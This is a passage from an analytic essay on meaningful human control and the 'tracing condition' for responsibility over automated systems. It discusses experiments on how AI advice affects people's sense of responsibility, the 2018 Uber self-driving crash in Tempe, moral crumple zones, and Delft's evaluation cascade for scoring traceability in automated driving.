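| 15 seconds to decide | 73.26 | .18 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.82 | |

Researchers conventionally call both effects large, but effect size measures a change relative to how much it varied from person to person. The drop with AI was only about six points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The sample was small and nobody was really at risk. The AI only gave advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

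The same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) compared an aggressive AI adviser with a conservative one. Cadets reported feeling less responsible with either adviser than with no AI, but an implicit measure of agency rose in the morally difficult scenarios. In *Split-Second Decisions*, which may share data with the 36-person study, cadets and officers again felt less responsible with AI, but seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when its advice was wrong. They were still more likely to make a wrong choice when the AI recommended it than when they decided without AI.

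*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that seem to point the other way. Participants (302, 602, 296 and 601 people) read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. They used sliders to divide responsibility between a human employee, whom some imagined themselves to be, and the employee's partner. They assigned more to the employee when the partner was an AI system than when it was a human colleague (d = 0.24 to 0.71). In the first study, for example, participants gave themselves 47.81 out of 100 with an AI partner and 40.81 with a human one. The second study suggests that the difference is partly because people see AI as less autonomous.

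These results are compatible with the Belgian ones because the studies made different comparisons. Salatino and colleagues compared having an AI adviser with deciding alone, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner. Perhaps sharing a decision with anyone makes people feel less responsible, and sharing it with another person has a larger effect. The bank studies are also limited because they were not preregistered, the mistakes were imaginary, and the slider between two team members did not let participants answer that neither was responsible.

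All these experiments asked people to rate their responsibility or agency after the event. But the tracing condition depends on what people expect before they act, and those expectations may differ from their later ratings.

### Effects on behaviour

Studies of honesty provide better evidence for the worry about motives. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, who behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. Scientific American reported that they were especially likely to cheat when they could give instructions that did not explicitly ask for cheating. A vague instruction may let people benefit from cheating without seeing it as something they did.

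In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI system in sharing out money gave significantly less to the recipient. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. This fits the worry, but people might equally have adopted that belief as an excuse after deciding to keep more. In both lines of research, people stood to gain from behaving badly, whereas a commander who neglects a check may gain only a little time.

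The military evidence on behaviour is weaker. In simulated decisions about whether to shoot, the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI advice made no detectable difference, apparently because participants relied on what they could see for themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months and then decide how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48.8% of the cadets with a robot and 47.6% of those with a human changed their answers. The cadets were evidently open to influence, but the robot influenced them about as much as the human did, and the researchers did not measure how responsible they felt. So there is some evidence that AI advice slightly lowers soldiers' sense of responsibility, but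 little evidence that this makes them careless.

### The objection from negligence

We often blame people for harm they never thought of as their concern. Suppose a landlord never has his boiler serviced because he assumes this is the tenant's job, and the tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. We blame the landlord partly for not knowing that the boiler was his responsibility. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives three conditions for being morally responsible for an action, and awareness of one's duty is not among them. One must have caused the action, be a moral agent and have a relevant duty.

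If awareness is unnecessary for blame, the moral awareness requirement may seem pointless. It could even reward indifference, since a company might prevent harms from being traced to anyone by employing people who never think about their responsibilities.

Defenders can reply that the requirement concerns control before the event. The same paper distinguishes proactive responsibility, which is having a duty, from retroactive responsibility, which is deserving blame for failing to perform it. The landlord had the duty and deserves the blame, but nobody was looking after the boiler. Similarly, people can deserve blame for a system that was outside meaningful human control, and may deserve it because they let that happen.

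Another reply is that people need only be in a position to know that they will be held responsible. The landlord could have read the lease, so he meets the requirement even though he never thought about the boiler. This answers the worry about indifferent companies, at least where their staff could easily have found out what they were responsible for.

Each reply works on its own, but they conflict, because a landlord who could have read the lease but didn't will not be prompted by it to get the boiler serviced. As with understanding, the best solution is to require actual awareness of this responsibility before anyone puts a system into use. When judging afterwards whether someone is to blame, it is enough that they were in a position to know.

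This affects the case in which commanders overestimate their weapon, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap. If the programmers could easily have asked who was responsible for warning the commanders, and the commanders could have asked for training, both groups may be negligent. In that case control has failed, but there are still people to blame. There is a gap in blame only if none of them had reason to ask.

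### Training, licences and clear roles

A person may have a legal duty without being aware of it. The lieutenant may never have read her standing orders, or may have learned them for an exam without connecting them to the switch in front of her. Giving someone the final decision also does not determine how responsible they will feel for it. In the Belgian experiment, participants always made the final decision themselves but felt less responsible when an AI system had advised them.

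Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point against Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep autonomous weapons under control by following existing NATO targeting procedures. They agree that legal and social rules help determine whom we can legitimately hold responsible, but argue that we cannot assume current rules will be enough for future weapons.

The law can still prevent harm without changing how anyone feels. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, gives the company a financial reason to test its products. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that such liability, unlike criminal responsibility, requires only fairly simple causal control. But the prospect of the company having to pay will not motivate an engineer who doesn't know that the tests are her job.

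Clear roles can deal with that problem if they are specific. The lieutenant will have a better idea of what she must answer for if she is made "responsible for checking scheduled flights before switching the system on" rather than just "responsible for the system". She also needs the time and authority to make that check, or the role merely makes her a scapegoat.

Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that encourage people to reflect on their responsibility, because designers cannot rely on people's immediate feelings. Before it starts, the missile system might prompt the lieutenant to list the flights she has checked. A prompt that needs a real answer should work better than a tick box, since people soon learn to dismiss routine warnings, as clinicians do with medication alerts.

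Training may help too, but the evidence is thin. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 236 West Point cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public, and concludes that training can make cadets more appropriately sceptical of AI. The comparison cannot establish this, because people who enter a military academy may already differ from those who do not. Being sceptical of a machine's answers is also different from knowing that one will be held responsible for them.

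Kuennen argues in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that officers therefore need training in character as well as technical knowledge. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* warns that exercises run with AI could accustom future officers to following patterns and spreading responsibility unless their teachers counteract this. Teachers could include plainly wrong advice in the exercises, since participants in *Split-Second Decisions* seemed to reconsider their responsibility when they received such advice.

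Before someone uses a system, an outside licensing body can check whether they know what they will be held responsible for. An examiner could ask drivers which of the car's mistakes they must correct, and refuse a licence to anyone who thinks the manufacturer will answer for all of them. Medicine already combines licences with a professional ethic. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that, under this ethic, clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool. But a licence shows only what its holder knew on the day of the exam. If a later software update lets the car change lanes by itself, the driver may not realise that they are now responsible for those lane changes too.

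## Finding the right person in a chain of designers and users

A licence can show that a driver understands a car and knows what others will hold them responsible for. In a large organisation, these two kinds of knowledge often belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require one person to have both.

### Why two half-qualified people are not enough

Let U(x) mean that person x meets the understanding requirement, and A(x) that x meets the moral awareness requirement. There are then two ways in which an organisation might claim to satisfy both:

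- **Split:** somebody understands the system and somebody is morally aware, or ∃x U(x) ∧ ∃y A(y).
- **Joined:** one person is both, or ∃x (U(x) ∧ A(x)).

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. In the two philosophers' example, the programmers and commanders meet these requirements only between them. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

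Suppose an autonomous weapon often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. The programmers saw this in tests and recorded it deep in a technical report, but they assume that a commander will decide where the weapon can safely go. The commander expects to answer for every attack, but she believes that the weapon recognises vehicles reliably, so she sends it into a farming district at harvest time. She would keep it away if she knew about the tractors, and the programmers would warn her if they thought it was their job. No one has both the knowledge and the motive to prevent a mistaken attack.

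Either commanders or programmers could close the gap. Saxon recommends training commanders, and the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus recommends making programmers aware of their moral responsibility. Training the commander is better here because she chooses where the weapon goes. A short briefing about tractors would be enough.

It is less clear how much one person must cover. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that "every action" of a system should be traceable to at least one human. This could mean that one person must answer for everything the system does, or only that someone must answer for each action, perhaps a different person each time. The second reading fits their wording better and is much easier to satisfy. One engineer could answer for how a car brakes and another for how it recognises pedestrians. But if a car hits someone because it both recognised them late and braked late,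 somebody needs to have understood how the two delays combine.

### Checking that a system lets you do your duty

Van den Hoven's idea of "meta-task responsibility" helps decide where in the chain to look. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that coordinate with nearby aircraft and steer the plane out of danger. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system. But they can override it, and sometimes should, for example when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs.

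The pilot's ordinary duty is to avoid a collision, but whether she can do so depends on the equipment. Her meta-task responsibility is to check the equipment beforehand or have someone check it for her. If the override switch is broken and she never tested it, she can do nothing once another plane is heading towards her, but her responsibility traces back to the test she skipped.

Now suppose the pilot did test the switch, but a badly designed indicator wrongly showed that it was working. She has done her part, so responsibility may trace to the people who designed or maintained the indicator. A pilot cannot inspect everything herself, so she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, whose duties include making it possible for her to do her job.

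These duties suggest an order for an investigation. Investigators would start with the person on the spot and ask whether that person could have done their duty at the time. If not, they would ask whether the person could have discovered the problem earlier and, if that was also impossible, who made it impossible. The scheme assumes that people can act on what they find. A pilot who discovers a broken switch must be able to refuse to fly. Refusing may be harder for an hourly worker who discovers a fault in an employer's test car.

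### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

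| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
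| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around her; a one-second delay in braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but the software misused their data. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane like a vehicle. The design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

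Uber deliberately delayed braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within its set limits could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard merely to soften the impact, so Uber was relying on Vasquez to act in an emergency.

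### The safety driver

By a rough calculation, an attentive driver had enough room to stop. At 44 mph the car travelled about 65 feet per second, and Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 70 feet. A driver who took two seconds to react would have travelled 130 feet before braking and stopped about 150 feet short of her. The NTSB found that the street lighting was sufficient, that nothing blocked the view, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

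By the time Vasquez looked up, Herzberg was only about 60 feet away and it was too late to stop. Like Dan the drunk driver, Vasquez had lost control by the final moment, so any responsibility she has traces back to an earlier choice, in her case looking away from the road.

The safety driver probably met both requirements of the tracing condition. Uber had given her at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She was also well placed to realise that others could blame her, because watching the road was her job and Uber could dismiss drivers for using a phone.

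A car therefore seems to satisfy the condition even though the person who was its main safeguard was looking elsewhere. The definition does not require that people be able to keep doing what the system relies on them to do, but later versions do. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, require that a controller also be able to steer the system's behaviour if the system's design calls for it. They cite extensive evidence that people almost inevitably become inattentive when a task demands too little of them, and argue that drivers without a fair opportunity to meet their obligations are less blameworthy.

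Vasquez had some excuse of this kind. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

A television show was also streaming to her account throughout the trip, which complacency does not fully explain. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone displaying a messaging program that Uber employees used. If they are right, her distraction came partly from her job, and Uber bears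 more of the responsibility.

The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. A driver had more than five seconds to respond in this crash, so fast reflexes were unnecessary. The difficult part was watching the road for a whole shift in a car that seldom needed help, a kind of monitoring that the Dutch driving examiners thought many people could not do.

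### Engineers, managers and regulators

Uber's engineers were in a similar position to the weapon's programmers. Some of them must have known about the braking delay because they designed it. They also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

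These engineers knew what the software would do in an emergency, but any who expected an alert driver to intervene would have misjudged the possible effects of using it. It would have been natural for them to see emergencies as the driver's responsibility, although the NTSB investigated the design and not individual engineers' beliefs about their duties.

Ignorance of jaywalking is a poor excuse, because Uber trained its drivers to expect it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. After the crash, the company changed the software to account for jaywalkers. It also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both braking systems could operate together. The danger was therefore foreseeable, and the engineers were able to fix at least part of the problem.

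Managers knew more about the drivers. In September and October 2017, Uber stopped putting two people in each car and gave both jobs to one person. The company said this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made it simpler to record events during a drive. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had examined recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

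The company had no safety division, and the head of operations carried out the duties of a safety manager. Judging by these duties, this was the person best placed to meet both requirements. The 18 violations gave managers "reason to know" that drivers looked at their phones, in the sense that the international tribunals applied to commanders. The head of operations could have foreseen this kind of crash if they also knew about the braking delay, and could have asked about it if they did not.

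Regulators understood little about the car because they had asked for little information. Arizona's 2015 rules for automated vehicles required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. New rules, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber had a driver in the car, so it did not have to submit one. The federal road safety agency invited companies to assess their own safety but did not require it.

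Whether regulators belong to the chain is debatable, since the 2018 definition lists designing, programming, operating and deploying, but not regulating. Mecacci and colleagues would include them, because they count a policymaker who regulates a system's deployment as a possible controller. Officials cannot study the software of every test car. It is more realistic for them to make companies show that a driver can do what the car requires. Similarly, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit.

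### The legal outcome

Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal proceedings. Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighbouring office. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter also recommended that Tempe police investigate Vasquez's conduct further (Insurance Journal, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

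Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions such as putting a second employee in the car, and that a crash had been only a matter of time.

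The NTSB's findings partly support both lawyers. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also named Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence, so a conviction does not show how responsibility divides among everyone else.

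### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for operators who take the blame despite having had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room did not directly show the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters. News reports nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

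Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning then sounded again each time a pilot made the right correction. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

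Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, after technicians typed commands quickly and the screen wrongly showed that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of investigation and the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it.

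The Tempe crash had both features. Within days, news programmes were repeatedly showing footage of Vasquez looking down, and Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish, writing before Vasquez was charged, treats the case as a likely moral crumple zone.

The description only partly fits. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to protect the reactor but had misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and was not looking at it. Blaming her is reasonable, but the engineers and managers are also to blame, because they set up a test in which one person's lapse could kill someone, even though they had good reason to expect such lapses.

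A rule that requires "at least one" responsible person could encourage this mistake. Mecacci and colleagues warn that manufacturers could use contracts to shift responsibility to users by requiring constant monitoring that users can hardly manage. A company might train a safety driver, have her sign a form, and declare that its car meets the tracing condition. Kozlovski rejects this kind of arbitrary designation. Meta-task responsibility offers further protection because it gives engineers and managers their own duty, which they must answer for even when the driver is at fault.

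### Whether a team or company could meet the condition together

Elish relates these cases to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. So many programmers and executives had a part in the Therac-25 that it was hard to identify the key individuals. An obvious response is to let the whole company satisfy the tracing condition. After all, the jury in the Benavides case assigned part of the responsibility to Tesla itself.

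Modern systems also seem too complicated for one person to understand fully. Uber's group had over 1,000 employees, and perhaps none of them could have explained the radar, the prediction software, the brakes and the training programme in detail. If tracing required one person who understood all the parts, almost every large system would fail the requirement, however carefully its makers worked. Mecacci and colleagues seem open to shared control, since they write that "an agent (or a group of agents)" may guide a system, and that an engineer or policymaker may be partially responsible for what it does.

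Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist on "individual humans along the chain", and their weapon example supports them. If an organisation could meet the condition by combining what its members know, the programmers and commanders would meet it, because together they understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it, but the tractors would still be in danger.

Uber would pass in the same way. Its trainers knew that pedestrians jaywalk, its engineers knew that the car delayed braking, and its managers knew that drivers used their phones. Together they knew almost everything needed to foresee the crash, but the knowledge was split between departments, so nobody used it to prevent the crash.

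A more demanding version of the collective view would require the members to share what they know. At a meeting before the tests, for example, an engineer could explain the braking delay, a trainer could describe the jaywalkers, and a manager could report the 18 phone violations. The group would then have to decide whether one driver per car was enough, and everyone would know that others might blame them for it. This group would have a good claim to understand the system together.

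But now the person chairing the meeting probably meets the condition on her own. She may not be able to check the engineer's code, but she knows that the car will not brake promptly in an emergency and that the driver may not be watching. That is enough understanding to stop the test or put a second person in the car. Requiring a single individual is therefore less demanding than it first appears, because one person can understand how a system is likely to fail without mastering every part of it.

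Some groups may still share knowledge properly even though nobody has the full picture, for instance because each member is allowed to see only part of a weapon's secret design. The members could follow a reliable procedure for combining their judgements, and it would be harsh to say that they have no control. The individual requirement is nevertheless safer as a general rule, because each member of a group can assume that somebody else will raise the alarm, and it is difficult to test from outside whether a procedure combines what the members know. An individual is easier to test, since an examiner can ask the chair how the car is likely to fail.

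Other people can also be responsible, even though only one such person is required. If a company appointed a safety chief to take the blame for everyone, the safety chief would become the moral crumple zone instead of the person in the car. The company can still owe compensation, and an engineer who hides a test result from the safety chief is at fault for doing so.

After the crash, Uber took both individual and collective measures. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and let any employee ask for tests to stop. It also created a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the software, and led by someone with long experience in safety management. The head of this department can bring together what the engineers, trainers and managers know, but may not have enough power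 to act on it.

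## Measuring traceability in automated driving

Uber reorganised its testing only after a pedestrian died. Engineers and regulators need a way to check whether anyone meets the tracing condition while a car is still in development, so that they can find such problems earlier. Between 2017 and 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology tried to develop a way to do this by scoring the people who might control a car. Researchers at Delft have since analysed interviews with Tesla drivers and watched people steer in a simulator to see how well drivers meet the condition.

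### The evaluation cascade

Simeon Calvert and other members of the project devised a scoring table called the evaluation cascade, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe. In each of its four rows, a rater scores every person who might control the car on a six-point scale, with 5 as the highest.

| Row | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| A. Operational control | How far the person exerts control over the car's operation, such as its steering and braking |
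| B. Human involvement | How far a human is involved |
| C. Understanding | How well the person can understand and use the system |
| D. Moral awareness | How well the person can understand their moral responsibility for the system |

Rows C and D correspond to the two requirements of the tracing condition. The team added rows A and B because control requires someone or something to operate the car, and human control requires a human.

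The driver is the obvious person to score, but a passenger, a designer or an employee in a back-up control centre could also meet the tracing condition, as Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) point out in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*.

To combine the scores, the rater takes the highest score that anyone received in a row, compares it with the result for the row above, and keeps the lower of the two. The result for row D is the car's final score. If A(i) is person i's score in row A, and so on, then:

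final score = min(max A(i), max B(i), max C(i), max D(i))

The team takes the highest score in each row, across all the people scored, because one person who does something perfectly may be enough. It then takes the lowest of these four results because a car needs all of them. An average would hide a low result. For example, a car with results of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would average 4, but the cascade gives it 1.

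### Scores for a dual-mode car

The team tried the cascade on a car that either a person or a computer can drive. The car scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 each for understanding and moral awareness, so its final score was 2 out of 5.

Because each result carries down to the next row, the result for moral awareness cannot exceed the result for understanding. A 2 in row D may mean that nobody scored higher than 2 for moral awareness, or that somebody scored 5 but the row above limited the result to 2. Which of these is true affects what would raise the final score, as some hypothetical changes show.

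| Hypothetical change | A | B | C | D (final score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published scores) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone reaches 5 for moral awareness | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone reaches 4 for understanding, but nobody exceeds 2 for moral awareness | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| People reach 5 for both | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Making people more aware of their responsibility would not raise the score here until somebody understood the car better. Human involvement would then limit the score to 4. A published cascade should therefore include the original ratings as well as the results carried down.

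Training drivers can raise the score for understanding, and so can better displays and warnings. After a review that covered 340 papers, Santoni de Sio and colleagues think such displays and warnings are still at an early stage. Changing what drivers have to do may raise the score more. The project found a critical mismatch between drivers' abilities and their tasks in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but still need a person to take over in an emergency. A car that could stop safely without help would be easier to understand and use.

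A single score for "the driver" also hides large differences between drivers. According to Calvert and colleagues, drivers can need anywhere from 2 to 26 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26. If a manufacturer rated only its typical driver, the score would be of little use for judging the slowest ones.

### When two people share a score

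The cascade takes the highest score in each row separately, so the scores for understanding and moral awareness can come from different people, as in the split version of the tracing condition. To require both of one person, the rater would have to take the lower of each person's two scores first, and only then choose the best person:

- **Split:** min(max C(i), max D(i))
- **Joined:** max over people of min(C(i), D(i))

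The joined score is never higher than the split score and can be much lower. An earlier paper from the same project, *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), shows why this matters. It examined three crashes: a Tesla that hit a trailer in Florida in 2016, the Uber test car in Tempe, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. It concluded that nobody met the tracing condition in any of them. The drivers should have realised that others might hold them responsible, but probably could not appreciate how the car would react or how slowly they would react. The designers knew the cars' limits but, judging by their companies' disclaimers, did not fully see themselves as responsible.

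Calvert and colleagues gave no numbers, but invented ones show what the cascade would do with such a case.

| | Understanding | Moral awareness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Designer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest score | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If rows A and B also score at least 4, the cascade gives this car a final score of 4 out of 5. The joined rule gives it 1, which fits the team's own conclusion about the crashes much better. The cascade needs this correction before anyone uses it to approve a car.

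### Judgements presented as numbers

The ratings are judgements, and some rest on indirect evidence. Calvert and colleagues rated the three drivers largely on the basis of general research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. That research is strong, but it does not show what a particular driver knew, and the NTSB later ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the Tempe crash. Calvert and colleagues also inferred the designers' attitudes from disclaimers, which may reflect legal advice rather than what the engineers believed.

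In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the pilots did not know that a new automatic control system was on board. A very low score for their understanding of that system would be easy to defend.

Most cases lie in between, so it matters whether independent raters agree. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the cascade as a subjective evaluation and give no figure for agreement between raters. Disagreement could have a large effect because the lowest row determines the result. If the other three rows score 5, and one rater gives the best-informed person 2 for understanding while another gives 4, their final scores for the car are also 2 and 4. Taking the lowest score also assumes that a 3 for understanding is as good as a 3 for moral awareness.

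*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) calls the cascade a quantitative evaluation. Santoni de Sio and colleagues had earlier called it qualitative, which seems more accurate. The cascade is a useful checklist because it requires raters to state who is supposed to understand the car, but a score of 2 out of 5 is a rater's judgement, not a measurement like a braking distance.

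### What Tesla drivers reported

Interviews can replace some of this guesswork with evidence about actual drivers. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 existing interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of its more capable system, Full Self-Driving Beta. Both systems steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. The researchers excluded four other interviews, which were in German, to avoid translation errors.

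They had to decide whose understanding to assess, and chose the driver because Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible. They also took their criteria from those instructions:

| Criterion | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether drivers typically stayed alert and kept their hands on the wheel |
| Capability | Whether they typically stayed prepared to take corrective action |
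| Moral awareness | Whether they maintained control of the car and responsibility for it |

The researchers then grouped the answers into themes, keeping those that at least five drivers had mentioned. Drivers varied in their confidence and did not follow the safety instructions consistently. How well they met the criteria depended on which of the two systems they used. Some firmly accepted responsibility, including one who answered "I strongly disagree" to the suggestion of not maintaining it. But Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research on Autopilot users, which found that long experience of a reliable system often led people to watch the road like passengers and, in extreme cases, to fall asleep. This suggests that accepting responsibility in an interview does not guarantee that a driver will keep watching the road.

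The study's measure of knowledge is weak because it records what drivers said they did. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel despite knowing the rule, or always hold it without knowing when the car is likely to fail. Tesla warned users of the test version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". To understand the system, a driver would need some idea of what it gets wrong and when.

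Another part of the study could have revealed misunderstandings. The researchers compared what drivers said about four safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, with Tesla's descriptions of them. When the two differed, they recorded that the feature had not worked as intended. But if a driver complains that the emergency brakes did not come on, either the brakes failed or the driver was wrong about when they should come on. The coding treats both as failures of the car, so the study cannot show how often drivers misunderstood the car.

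The drivers were also unusual. The researchers found them through Tesla groups on social media and through other participants, and Tesla had selected users of the test version partly by their safety scores. They may know more about their cars than most owners and drive more carefully, so ordinary drivers might well do worse. They also had reason to describe themselves as careful, since Tesla used their driving data to decide whether they could keep the test version.

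Choosing the driver in advance also limits what the study can show about tracing. A company's instructions show only whom it wants to be responsible, and the jury in the Benavides case still found Tesla partly responsible. Even if every driver had failed all three criteria, someone at Tesla might have met the tracing condition.

### Steering together or taking turns

How much drivers take part may depend on how they share the steering with the car. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the computer both apply force to the steering wheel, so each can sense the other's input. Under traded control, the computer steers except while the driver is pushing the wheel hard enough to take over. Cars on sale differ in a similar way. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the time of the research, lane-centring systems from Ford and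 Nissan stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but those from Tesla and General Motors did not.

The experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared the two kinds of control. Twenty-four students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants only steered. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. Each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times under each kind of control.

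During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make dangerous mistakes. They measured how participants steered and, after each automated drive, asked them to rate seven statements from 1 to 10 about matters such as whether they had felt responsible and had enough control.

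The researchers predicted eight differences in behaviour between the two kinds of control and found four of them:

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time when the car failed | 1.33 standard deviations longer | < 0.001 |
| Driver's maximum force on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to a possible collision | 0.35 standard deviations shorter | 0.03 |
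| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations lower | < 0.001 |

Shared control therefore seems safer in this task, though some of the differences may come from the method. Under shared control, the researchers counted a takeover when the driver began to steer against the computer, but under traded control they counted one only when the computer gave way. They also detected the driver's reaction differently in each condition.

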